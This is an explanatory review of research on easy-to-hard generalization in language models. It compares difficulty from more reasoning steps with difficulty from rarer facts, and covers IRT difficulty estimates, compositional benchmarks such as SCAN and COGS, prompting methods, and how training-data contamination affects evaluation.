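A 40-digit sum is harder than a 10-digit sum because it repeats the same steps more times. A college biology question may be harder than a high-school one only because it depends on a rarer fact. Researchers use the phrase "easy-to-hard generalization" for both, but a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

### More steps or rarer facts

In most synthetic tasks, one number, such as the number of digits in an addition problem or points in a graph, sets the difficulty. Raising it adds steps but requires no new facts. Adding two 40-digit numbers requires only the 100 sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying.

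Benchmark studies usually start from what people find hard. Hase and colleagues define difficulty by how well people can label a question. A question may be hard because it takes special training, takes a long time or leaves people unsure of their answer. A question's school grade level and expert ratings of its difficulty are stand-ins for this measure. A question that is hard in this sense can still take only one step to answer.

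The examples Kordi, Nayak and colleagues give in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* include a college question that Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B both got right and a high-school question that both got wrong. The college question describes an enzyme that moves a nitrogen group from one molecule to another and asks what type of enzyme it is. The answer is a transferase, and anyone who knows the word needs almost no further reasoning. The high-school question asks how many people to poll for a margin of error of at most 2.5%, with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.025² ≈ 1,536.6, so the answer is 1,537. The options also include 1,536, so a model that knows the formula can still get the question wrong by rounding down.

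High-school examples can draw out what a model already knows about enzymes, but solving a long sum requires a procedure that works at any length. A high SGR on college questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will generalize to longer calculations.

Adding steps can also make natural questions harder. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paired each easy question with a hard one that requires everything the easy one does and more. For example, an easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are. On the math pairs, Llama-2-70B's accuracy fell from 70.5% on the easy questions to 23.2% on the hard ones, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell only from 96.2% to 92.8%.

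The study mainly examines the reverse failure, where a model solves the hard question but misses the easy one. When GPT-4 Turbo got a hard math question right, it got the easy version right 96.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for Llama-2-7B. In one of GPT-4's failures, the easy question contained an unnecessary detail, and the model used it in an extra step after reaching the right answer.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,500 GSM8k problems and found that a larger share of hard problems generally made it more consistent. A mixture of 80% hard and 20% easy problems did better than hard problems alone. This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because consistency on easy questions differs from accuracy on hard ones.

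### Difficulty estimated from models' answers

Kordi and colleagues set human opinion aside and measured difficulty by which language models get a question right. They used item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, in its simplest form, the Rasch model:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θⱼ − βᵢ))),

where θⱼ is the ability of model j and βᵢ is the difficulty of question i. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. If its ability is two units above the question's difficulty, the chance is 88%, and if it is two units below, 12%. The method looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the observed answers.

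The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site with test results for language models. Each of the six datasets had results from 4,354 to 5,870 models. The datasets were ARC, GSM8k, the hardest of MATH's five levels, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (a set of reasoning tasks), and MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries). The researchers sorted each dataset's questions by estimated difficulty and split them into ten equal bins.

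All the models answered the same questions within a dataset, so the Rasch ranking should be almost the same as a ranking by how many models got each question wrong. More elaborate versions of IRT also estimate how well a question separates strong models from weak ones, or how often a guess succeeds. Kordi and colleagues tried several of these and found them less sensible. For example, one put questions that no model could answer in the middle of the scale.

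The ranking hardly depends on which leaderboard models are included. Random samples of a quarter of the models gave nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.998 (1 would mean an identical order). Two newer Qwen3 models, which were not used in the estimates, also did worse on the harder bins.

Language makes a bigger difference. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of the same questions in several languages, using a version of IRT that also accounts for how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. The average rank correlation between languages was only 0.48 for grade-school math problems and 0.47 for MMLU. Translating a problem doesn't change how many steps it takes, so the estimates must also reflect something else, such as how well the models read each language or mistakes in the translations.

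### Where people and models agree

Most human measures of difficulty correlated weakly or not at all with the IRT estimates. The table shows some of the strongest correlations Kordi and colleagues found, and two negative ones.

| Dataset | Human measure | Rank correlation with IRT difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Length of answer | 0.56 |
| GSM8k | Number of reasoning steps | 0.49 |
| BBH | Length of question | 0.42 |
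| MATH | Number of reasoning steps | −0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | Length of answer | −0.28 |

On GSM8k, problems with more steps are harder for the models, as someone who studies synthetic tasks would expect, but the MATH result doesn't match that expectation. The MATH problems all come from one difficulty level, which can be at most part of the explanation. A narrow range tends to weaken correlations, but answer length still had a correlation of 0.56 on the same problems. It may also be less clear what counts as a step in a competition solution than in a grade-school one.

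Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) report much better agreement between models and people in *Easy2Hard-Bench*. They also estimated difficulty from leaderboard results, then asked people which of two questions was harder, so guessing would match the estimates 50% of the time. The majority of five people agreed with the estimates on 94% of GSM8k pairs, 74% of ARC pairs and 73% of pairs from Winogrande, a test of common sense.

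Some of this agreement may come from the method, because the earlier study, according to Kordi and colleagues, selected leaderboard models whose difficulty rankings best matched human judgments. The two kinds of figures are also closer than they look, since a rank correlation of 0.49 means that two measures order roughly two-thirds of random pairs the same way.

Many participants told Ding and colleagues that they had trouble ranking the ARC and Winogrande pairs, but none had trouble with GSM8k. The researchers suggest that people can judge the amount of reasoning in an arithmetic problem more easily than the difficulty of a science fact. If so, people and models agree best when difficulty depends on the amount of reasoning, which is roughly what it means in synthetic tasks.

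Other studies find weak agreement between people and models about which problems are hard. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' miss rates on New York Times word puzzles with difficulty for 10,000 human solvers per puzzle, and found correlations between 0.28 and 0.42. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) used deliberately obscured code and found average correlations of about 0.24 to 0.30 for reasoning models and no significant correlation for models tuned for coding or for following instructions.

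Asking a language model is not a good way to measure how hard a question is for people. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models were not reliably better at estimating what students find difficult. The models' estimates tended to agree with one another and differ from the students' results.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that human measures of difficulty are poorly suited to studying language models. But models seem to represent human difficulty internally. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on the internal vectors of 60 models. For problems from a high-school math competition, the probes' estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with human difficulty. Probes for model-based difficulty, which is measured by models' performance, did much worse. As reinforcement learning improved one small Qwen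 model, its probe for human difficulty improved, while its probe for model-based difficulty got worse.

Human difficulty also matters for supervision, even where it predicts models' mistakes poorly. A developer who worries about running out of reliable labels needs to know how models do on questions that people find hard, and the IRT scale doesn't identify those. One third-grade question in the hardest ARC bin, which any adult could label, asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving.

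### Training on one bin at a time

Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time. They measured each fine-tuned model's accuracy on the other nine bins and subtracted the accuracy of the same model without fine-tuning.

The gains were generally largest in neighboring bins and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large enough, fine-tuning sometimes made a model worse than before. On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on nearby easy bins after training on the easiest one, but did badly from about the middle of the scale upward. Training on the hardest BBH questions also lowered accuracy on easy ones.

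Fine-tuning on ARC changed almost nothing, whichever difficulty bin the model trained on. On GSM8k, the Qwen models improved moderately across difficulty levels, but the Llama models did not improve for most bins.

These results are a less direct challenge to the claim that easy data can replace hard data than Kordi and colleagues suggest, because they did not measure how much hard training data helps on new hard questions. They trained each model on every question in its bin, which left no questions of the same difficulty for a fair test, so the SGR for the hardest bin can't be calculated. The ARC result may just mean that there was no gain to recover with easy data. On MMLU-Pro, the larger gains between neighboring bins do suggest that hard data would have helped more.

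Some of the differences are uncertain because the bins are small. A MuSR bin has about 76 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost 6 points. MMLU-Pro results are more reliable because each bin has about 1,200 questions, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. The study used one random seed throughout. The same pattern appears in several models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the models were tested on the same questions and could share the same quirks.

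The models had also already been tuned to follow instructions, whereas Hase and colleagues' main results come from a base version of Llama 2. If that tuning had already elicited what the models knew, the elicitation account would predict small gains from training on a few hundred more exam questions, whether easy or hard.

Fine-tuning can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues trained models on the answers or solutions supplied with MATH, every model did worse than it had without training. They replaced those solutions with correct ones written by Qwen and Llama models, in a style closer to the models' own. They did not do this for the other datasets, so part of any drop below the starting accuracy there could come from imitating an unhelpful style of answer.

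The tests also stopped each written answer at 256 tokens, which could cut off long solutions to hard math problems. Fine-tuning might then raise a model's score just by teaching it to write shorter answers. Wrong answer keys are a smaller concern. They make a question look hard because correct answers are marked wrong, but the researchers found only five wrong keys in the hardest GSM8k bin, less than 4% of its questions.

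### The same word with a different baseline

In a similar experiment, Ding and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, each on one of seven difficulty bins of competition math or GSM8k, but used a different baseline, a model trained on an equally large random mixture. Models again did best at difficulties close to those they had trained on, and training on harder problems transferred especially poorly. The difficulty of the competition problems was based on students' results, so this pattern doesn't depend on using models to measure difficulty.

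Their baseline is stricter than that of Kordi and colleagues, because a random mixture contains problems at every level. A model can do worse than the one trained on the mixture and still do better than it did before fine-tuning. On chess puzzles, small GPT-2 models first trained on real chess games transferred across a wider range of difficulties.

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Hase and colleagues. They had each model attempt every GSM8k training problem five times, then trained it with GRPO on either the 10% it solved most often or the 10% it failed most often. Accuracy on the ordinary test set rose by the following number of percentage points.

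| Model | Easiest 10% | Hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 40.3 |

This is partly because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves. "Easy" here therefore means that the model can already solve the problem. Llama started with lower accuracy and still failed some of its easiest problems. It learned almost as much from the easiest problems as from the hardest.

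All of these problems come from grade-school math, so people can label the "hard" ones without special training. The result supports collecting problems that the model fails, even if people find them easy. Pikus and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on 15 much harder competition problems. Only training on hard examples raised the share it solved within eight attempts, from 33.3% to 40.0%, but that is a difference of one problem.

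### Two scores for the same results

Researchers who agree about difficulty can still reach opposite conclusions if they score success differently. In a hypothetical example, one team fine-tunes a language model on a few hundred sums and tests it on 40-digit addition. Another team fine-tunes the same model on science questions and tests it on college questions with four options. Each team compares no training, training on easy problems and training on hard problems.

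| | 40-digit addition | College science |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely correct, no training | 0% | 70% |
| Entirely correct, easy training | 18% | 71% |
| Entirely correct, hard training | 20% | 80% |
| Gain from easy training | 18 points | 1 point |
| SGR | 90% | 10% |

Researchers who study length generalization would call the addition result a failure, because the model trained on short sums gets only 18% of the long ones right. By the SGR, it is a success, at (18 − 0)/(20 − 0) = 90%. The science model answers 71% of the hard questions correctly, but its SGR is only (71 − 70)/(80 − 70) = 10%, because training on easy questions raised its accuracy by just one percentage point.

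Correcting for guessing would lower the science model's 71% to about 61% but leave the SGR at 10%, because the correction scales both gaps by the same factor. Scoring each digit separately would raise the addition model's score considerably, because an exact-match score of 18% could come from errors in only about 4% of the digits.

A developer would use the SGR to decide which data to collect, and the plain accuracy to decide whether to rely on the model's answers. Readers can calculate either if a study reports all three accuracies.

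### Separating steps from facts

A fair comparison would vary the number of steps and the rarity of the facts separately, within one kind of question. For example, a program could list animals and ask how many legs they have in total. A list of three animals, all dogs or spiders, requires few steps and only common facts. Extending it to twelve dogs and spiders would add steps without requiring rarer facts. To test a rarer fact with the same number of steps, the program could replace one of the three animals with a woodlouse, which has 14 legs. Irrelevant sentences could keep all the questions equally long, so that unfamiliar positions don't add a third kind of difficulty.

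The researchers would train one architecture from both random and pretrained weights, using the same tokens, answer format and number of examples. They would first have to teach both versions how many legs each animal has, because the randomly initialized model would not know. They would set aside new test questions at every difficulty level and repeat the training with several random seeds.

The elicitation account predicts that, on short lists with rare animals, the pretrained model will do about as well after training on common animals as after training on rare ones. The small-network results predict that accuracy will fall on lists longer than those in training, even when every animal is common. If the pretrained model also handled the longer lists and the randomly initialized one failed, pretraining would have helped with the kind of difficulty studied in small-network research.

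## Whether pretrained models have already seen the hard cases

A pretrained model fine-tuned on sums of up to 10 digits may already have been trained on longer ones in pretraining. It could get a 15-digit sum right by recall, if its training data contained that sum in the same or different wording, or by interpolation, if the sum is new but pretraining included others at least as long. It could also extend a rule to a sum longer than any it was trained on at any stage. A network trained from scratch on the same short sums could succeed only by extending a rule.

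If a model relies on recall, its accuracy should depend on which problems appear in its training text, and should fall when the names or numbers change, even if the problem gets no harder. A model that interpolates should handle those changes but fail on problems longer than any in its pretraining data, while a model that extends a rule should still solve them. Telling interpolation from extension therefore requires knowing what the pretraining data contained. For example, SmolLM's later checkpoints did better on long sums, but they could have been either interpolating or extending a rule.

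### Long commands in SCAN

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in tests of compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" is paired with three jumps, and "jump around right" with four repetitions of a right turn followed by a jump.

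They trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. They also trained networks on the 16,990 commands that need at most 22 actions and tested them on the other 3,920, which need 24 to 48. The best of 180 network designs averaged 20.8%, and the design that did best across all their experiments got 13.8%. The networks failed partly because they ended their outputs at the wrong point. When the researchers supplied the correct length, these scores rose to 60.2% and 23.6%.

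A network might also fail this test because the commands combine words in new ways, even if it could cope with their length. About 80% of the test commands contain a phrase such as "walk around left thrice", according to *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020). That phrase alone takes 24 actions, so it can't appear in the training commands.

### What pretraining changed

In *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020) trained the smallest T5 model on SCAN from random weights and from pretrained weights. They also fine-tuned larger pretrained versions. The table compares results on the length test with results on a test where the verb "jump" appears in very few contexts in the training data and the model has to use it in new commands. CGPS, an architecture that other researchers designed with SCAN in mind, processes the identity of each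 word separately from the structure of the command.

| Model | New uses of "jump" | Longer action sequences |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small, random weights | 1.4% | 19.4% |
| T5-small, pretrained | 84.1% | 10.9% |
| T5-base, pretrained | 99.5% | 14.4% |
| T5-11B, pretrained | 98.3% | 2.0% |
| CGPS, trained from scratch | 98.8% | 20.3% |

Pretraining almost solved the new-verb problem but made the length problem worse. The largest model did worst on length, though that figure comes from a single run. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives similar words similar vectors, so a model that has learned "walk twice" can treat "jump" the same way. Similar vectors would not help with longer sequences. T5 had processed much longer sequences in pretraining, so exposure to long text was evidently not enough to make it extrapolate to longer sequences on a new task.

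CGPS did not do well elsewhere. On a difficult test of turning English questions into database queries, it scored 7.1%, compared with 21.4% for T5-small trained from scratch and 40.9% for the largest pretrained T5. Even on this test, pretraining helped only with lengths that appeared in the training data.

Wider training data can help a network handle the new verb without pretraining. Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* that simple changes to the training distribution let standard networks solve this kind of test almost perfectly. Pretraining might work partly in the same way, by exposing the model to many verbs in many contexts.

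SCAN results are also a poor guide to results on other tests. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) checked whether 18 tests of compositional generalization ranked six kinds of models in the same order. The average rank correlation was 0.54 between tests built from human-written data, but only 0.19 between synthetic and human-written tests. Between tests of length generalization, it was 0.16 across four datasets. Rankings of only six models are noisy, but these figures give little reason to expect a model that does well on synthetic commands to do well on natural questions.

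### Splitting a command into parts

Prompting gave a very different result on the same length test. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) got 99.7% with code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 for code, without fine-tuning, in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

Least-to-most prompting has two stages. In the first, a prompt with eight examples shows the model how to split a command into simpler ones. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example "look around right thrice and walk twice", which becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". In the second stage, a prompt with 14 examples shows the model how to translate commands into actions. The model translates "look right", then translates "look around right" with its first answer added to the prompt, and so on. Each translation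 adds only one modifier to a command the model has already translated.

Chain-of-thought prompting with the same 14 examples, but without splitting the problem into parts, scored 16.2%. Leaving out the explanations as well gave 16.7%. Least-to-most prompting also helped weaker models, but they reached only 60.7% and 76.0%, so its success also depends on what the model can already do.

SCAN had been public for years, so code-davinci-002 could have trained on it. But a model that remembered the answers should have done well with any of the three prompts, so recall is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear whether the model extended a rule. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues chose the 14 examples to cover the full meaning of SCAN's commands, so the prompt more or less contained the rules. The model also never had to write a long sequence, because it wrote repetition as multiplication. For "run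 around right thrice", it wrote ("TURN_RIGHT" + "RUN") * 4 * 3, which a script then expanded into 24 actions. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same notation, so the difference in accuracy must come from splitting a long problem into short ones that the model could already handle.

In another of their tasks, the number of steps does grow. The model has to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The examples had two and three words.

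| Prompt | 4 words | 8 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chain of thought | 84.2% | 50.2% | 31.8% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 83.0% | 74.0% |

As the input grows from 4 to 12 words, accuracy with least-to-most prompting falls by about 3% of its value for each extra word, compared with 11% for chain of thought. In most of the errors, the model found the right letters but dropped or added one when joining them. The model seems to apply a general method with occasional slips.

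### Familiar words and new ones

In COGS, another benchmark, a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. The training set has about 24,000 examples, and certain words appear in only one of them. "Hedgehog", for example, appears once as the subject of a sentence, and the test uses it as an object, as in "The cat saw the hedgehog". A network trained from scratch has to infer from other nouns that "hedgehog" can be an object. A pretrained model has almost certainly processed many sentences with hedgehogs as objects, so leaving this use out of the training set no longer ensures that it is new to the model.

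Researchers checked how much this matters by replacing the controlled words. T5-base fine-tuned on the original COGS got 83% of the generalization test right. With invented words such as "bahufowu", which do not occur in T5's pretraining text, accuracy fell to between 64% and 69%. With entirely new tokens, whose vectors started at random values, it fell to 32%. Two other ways of choosing the starting vectors gave 6%.

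In the version with new tokens, pretraining lowered accuracy from 75% for a small T5 model trained from scratch to 28% for the fully pretrained version. The decline was not steady, since a model pretrained on a billion tokens still got 72%.

The drop to 32% probably overstates how much familiarity had inflated the original score. A new token's vector differs from every vector the pretrained layers have learned to process, and the model must learn it from a single training sentence. T5-base was less accurate than usual even on new sentences that used the new tokens in familiar positions. SmolLM performed well with new tokens in mazes, but those tokens appeared throughout its fine-tuning data. Invented words are a fairer test because they are made of pieces the model has already learned, as an unfamiliar name would be. On that test, familiar words accounted for 14 to 19 points of T5's score,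 and most of the score remained without them.

Sun, Williams and Hupkes repeated the test with invented words on SCAN and on human-written questions for a geography database. Accuracy again dropped sharply for the pretrained models but not for the models trained from scratch.

But pretraining must provide more than knowledge of English words. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that models pretrained only on other languages, or only on program code, also did much better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly hurt performance.

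COGS also tests new sentence structures, where familiar words are little help. In one test, a phrase such as "on the table" modifies the subject, although in training it modified only the object. Every model in *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization* (2021) scored zero on this test, including a pretrained T5 that was almost perfect on the tests of new word combinations. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts compare an easy COGS task with a hard one on which they report that no present-day model makes any progress. They argue that such differences come from the tasks themselves, so a failure on COGS need not mean that a model can't generalize at all.

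### Common numbers and likely answers

If a model has learned multiplication as a rule, it should multiply 23 about as well as 24. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, using GPT-J, whose pretraining text is public. They counted how often each number appears in that text, then asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. With two examples in the prompt, it got 35.9% right overall. Accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth than when it was among the least common tenth, though even the rare numbers appeared millions of times. The gap was 16.8 points for addition, which the model did much better.

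Razeghi and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the difference. Common numbers such as 10 and 20 are also easier to multiply, though this is a less convincing explanation for why accuracies on 23 and 24 differed by more than 20 points. When the task was to convert decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, the model got everything right with 16 examples, so the gap disappeared, as we would expect if it had learned a rule.

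These experiments also test the elicitation explanation, that examples draw out what a model learned in pretraining. If that is right, more examples should help most on problems that pretraining covered well. In one version of the task, the symbol # replaced "times", and the model had to infer its meaning from the examples. Going from 2 examples to 16 raised accuracy from 3.1% to 11.0%. The researchers also ranked the problems by how often the first number and the answer appear close together in the pretraining text. The accuracy gap between the top and bottom tenths grew from 14.2 to 42.6 percentage points. Some growth was to be expected, because the gap can't be large when nearly every answer is wrong. But with 16 examples, the model must have solved at least 42.6% of the problems in the top tenth while solving 11.0% overall, as elicitation predicts.

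Familiarity can affect a model's answer even when the model can't have memorized that answer. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher. It got 51% right when the decoded text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. Their later study, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. However, o1 was still more accurate on likely examples and used less reasoning on them.

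### Searching the training data

GPT-J is old and weak by current standards, but Olmo 3, a recent model, also has public training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data for semantic duplicates. These are examples that are worded differently from a test problem but teach the model how to solve it. One test problem is to write a function that flattens nested lists, and the training data contained a differently written function that does the same thing.

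A search of the training data for Olmo, a language model, used vector similarity to find possible duplicates of test problems and another language model to judge them. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the competition problems from CodeForces. Developers usually try to remove test problems from their training data, but most methods for doing so look for matching text, and the best standard method caught only 6.5% of the duplicates. At least 49.5% of the test problems in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of the training datasets, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

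Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on altered duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, and its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it hadn't been trained on. Its accuracy did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, though it was close to guessing there. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, which they estimate is the natural rate, accuracy on the held-out MuSR problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. They searched for existing duplicates of MuSR problems and found none, so this experiment shows how much contamination could raise a score, but not that it raised Olmo's score on MuSR.

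These gains look more like interpolation than recall, because they extended to problems with no duplicates in the fine-tuning data. They also show why removing only the test questions isn't enough. Hase and colleagues' benchmarks were all public before Llama 2, and a model that has trained on similar questions may need only a reminder of the task. Easy and hard examples could then work equally well as reminders, which would push the SGR towards 100%.

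The search could also support a more direct test of elicitation. Researchers could divide hard CodeForces problems into those with and without duplicates in Olmo's data, put easy examples in the prompt and compare the gains. Elicitation predicts a larger gain on problems with duplicates. The two groups would have to be equally difficult, because Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier problems are more likely to have duplicates. The researchers would also need to search the other 99% of the pretraining data.

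When a model's training data is secret, researchers can test it on problems written after the data was collected. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared scores on competition problems from before and after each model's cutoff date. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.01 points higher on the older problems, o3 0.44 and DeepSeek-R1 0.40. Only a fifth of the problems were written after Gemini's cutoff, and the pattern was mixed or reversed in some competitions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gaps.

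*MathArena* (2025) tested over 50 models on 162 problems from competitions held in 2025. It found signs of contamination in older benchmarks, but also substantial progress on the new problems, so recall of published answers can't explain all of the improvement in mathematics. But a new problem can still resemble an old one, so testing only on new problems is better at ruling out recall than interpolation. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tries to measure this kind of resemblance. It uses the large record of chess games to estimate how densely a secret training set is likely to cover different kinds of positions.

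### When prior exposure matters

Someone who only needs correct answers might not care how a model gets them. An answer the model has memorized helps a student with a physics question as much as one it works out. A developer who wants a model to handle longer problems can add longer examples to its training data, as Tong and colleagues did with routes, and interpolation will then be enough.

This reply is weaker when people have no reliable answers to the hard questions, which is the situation that motivates easy-to-hard generalization. A developer would first test the model on hard questions with known answers, which are the ones most likely to have duplicates in the training data. Suppose 70% of the test questions have duplicates, and the model gets 90% of those right but only 40% of the others. It would score 75% overall (0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 40). On equally hard questions that nobody has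 answered, the developer should expect something closer to 40%.

Some questions without a reliable label aren't new in this sense. They are only expensive to label, and the answer is in a specialist textbook that the model has trained on. Recall helps with these, although a model that favors familiar answers may repeat a common mistake. Other questions have no published answer but need the same steps as many that do, so interpolation might be enough. An overall test score can't distinguish these situations. Developers have access to their own training data, so they could report accuracy separately for hard questions with and without close duplicates there.
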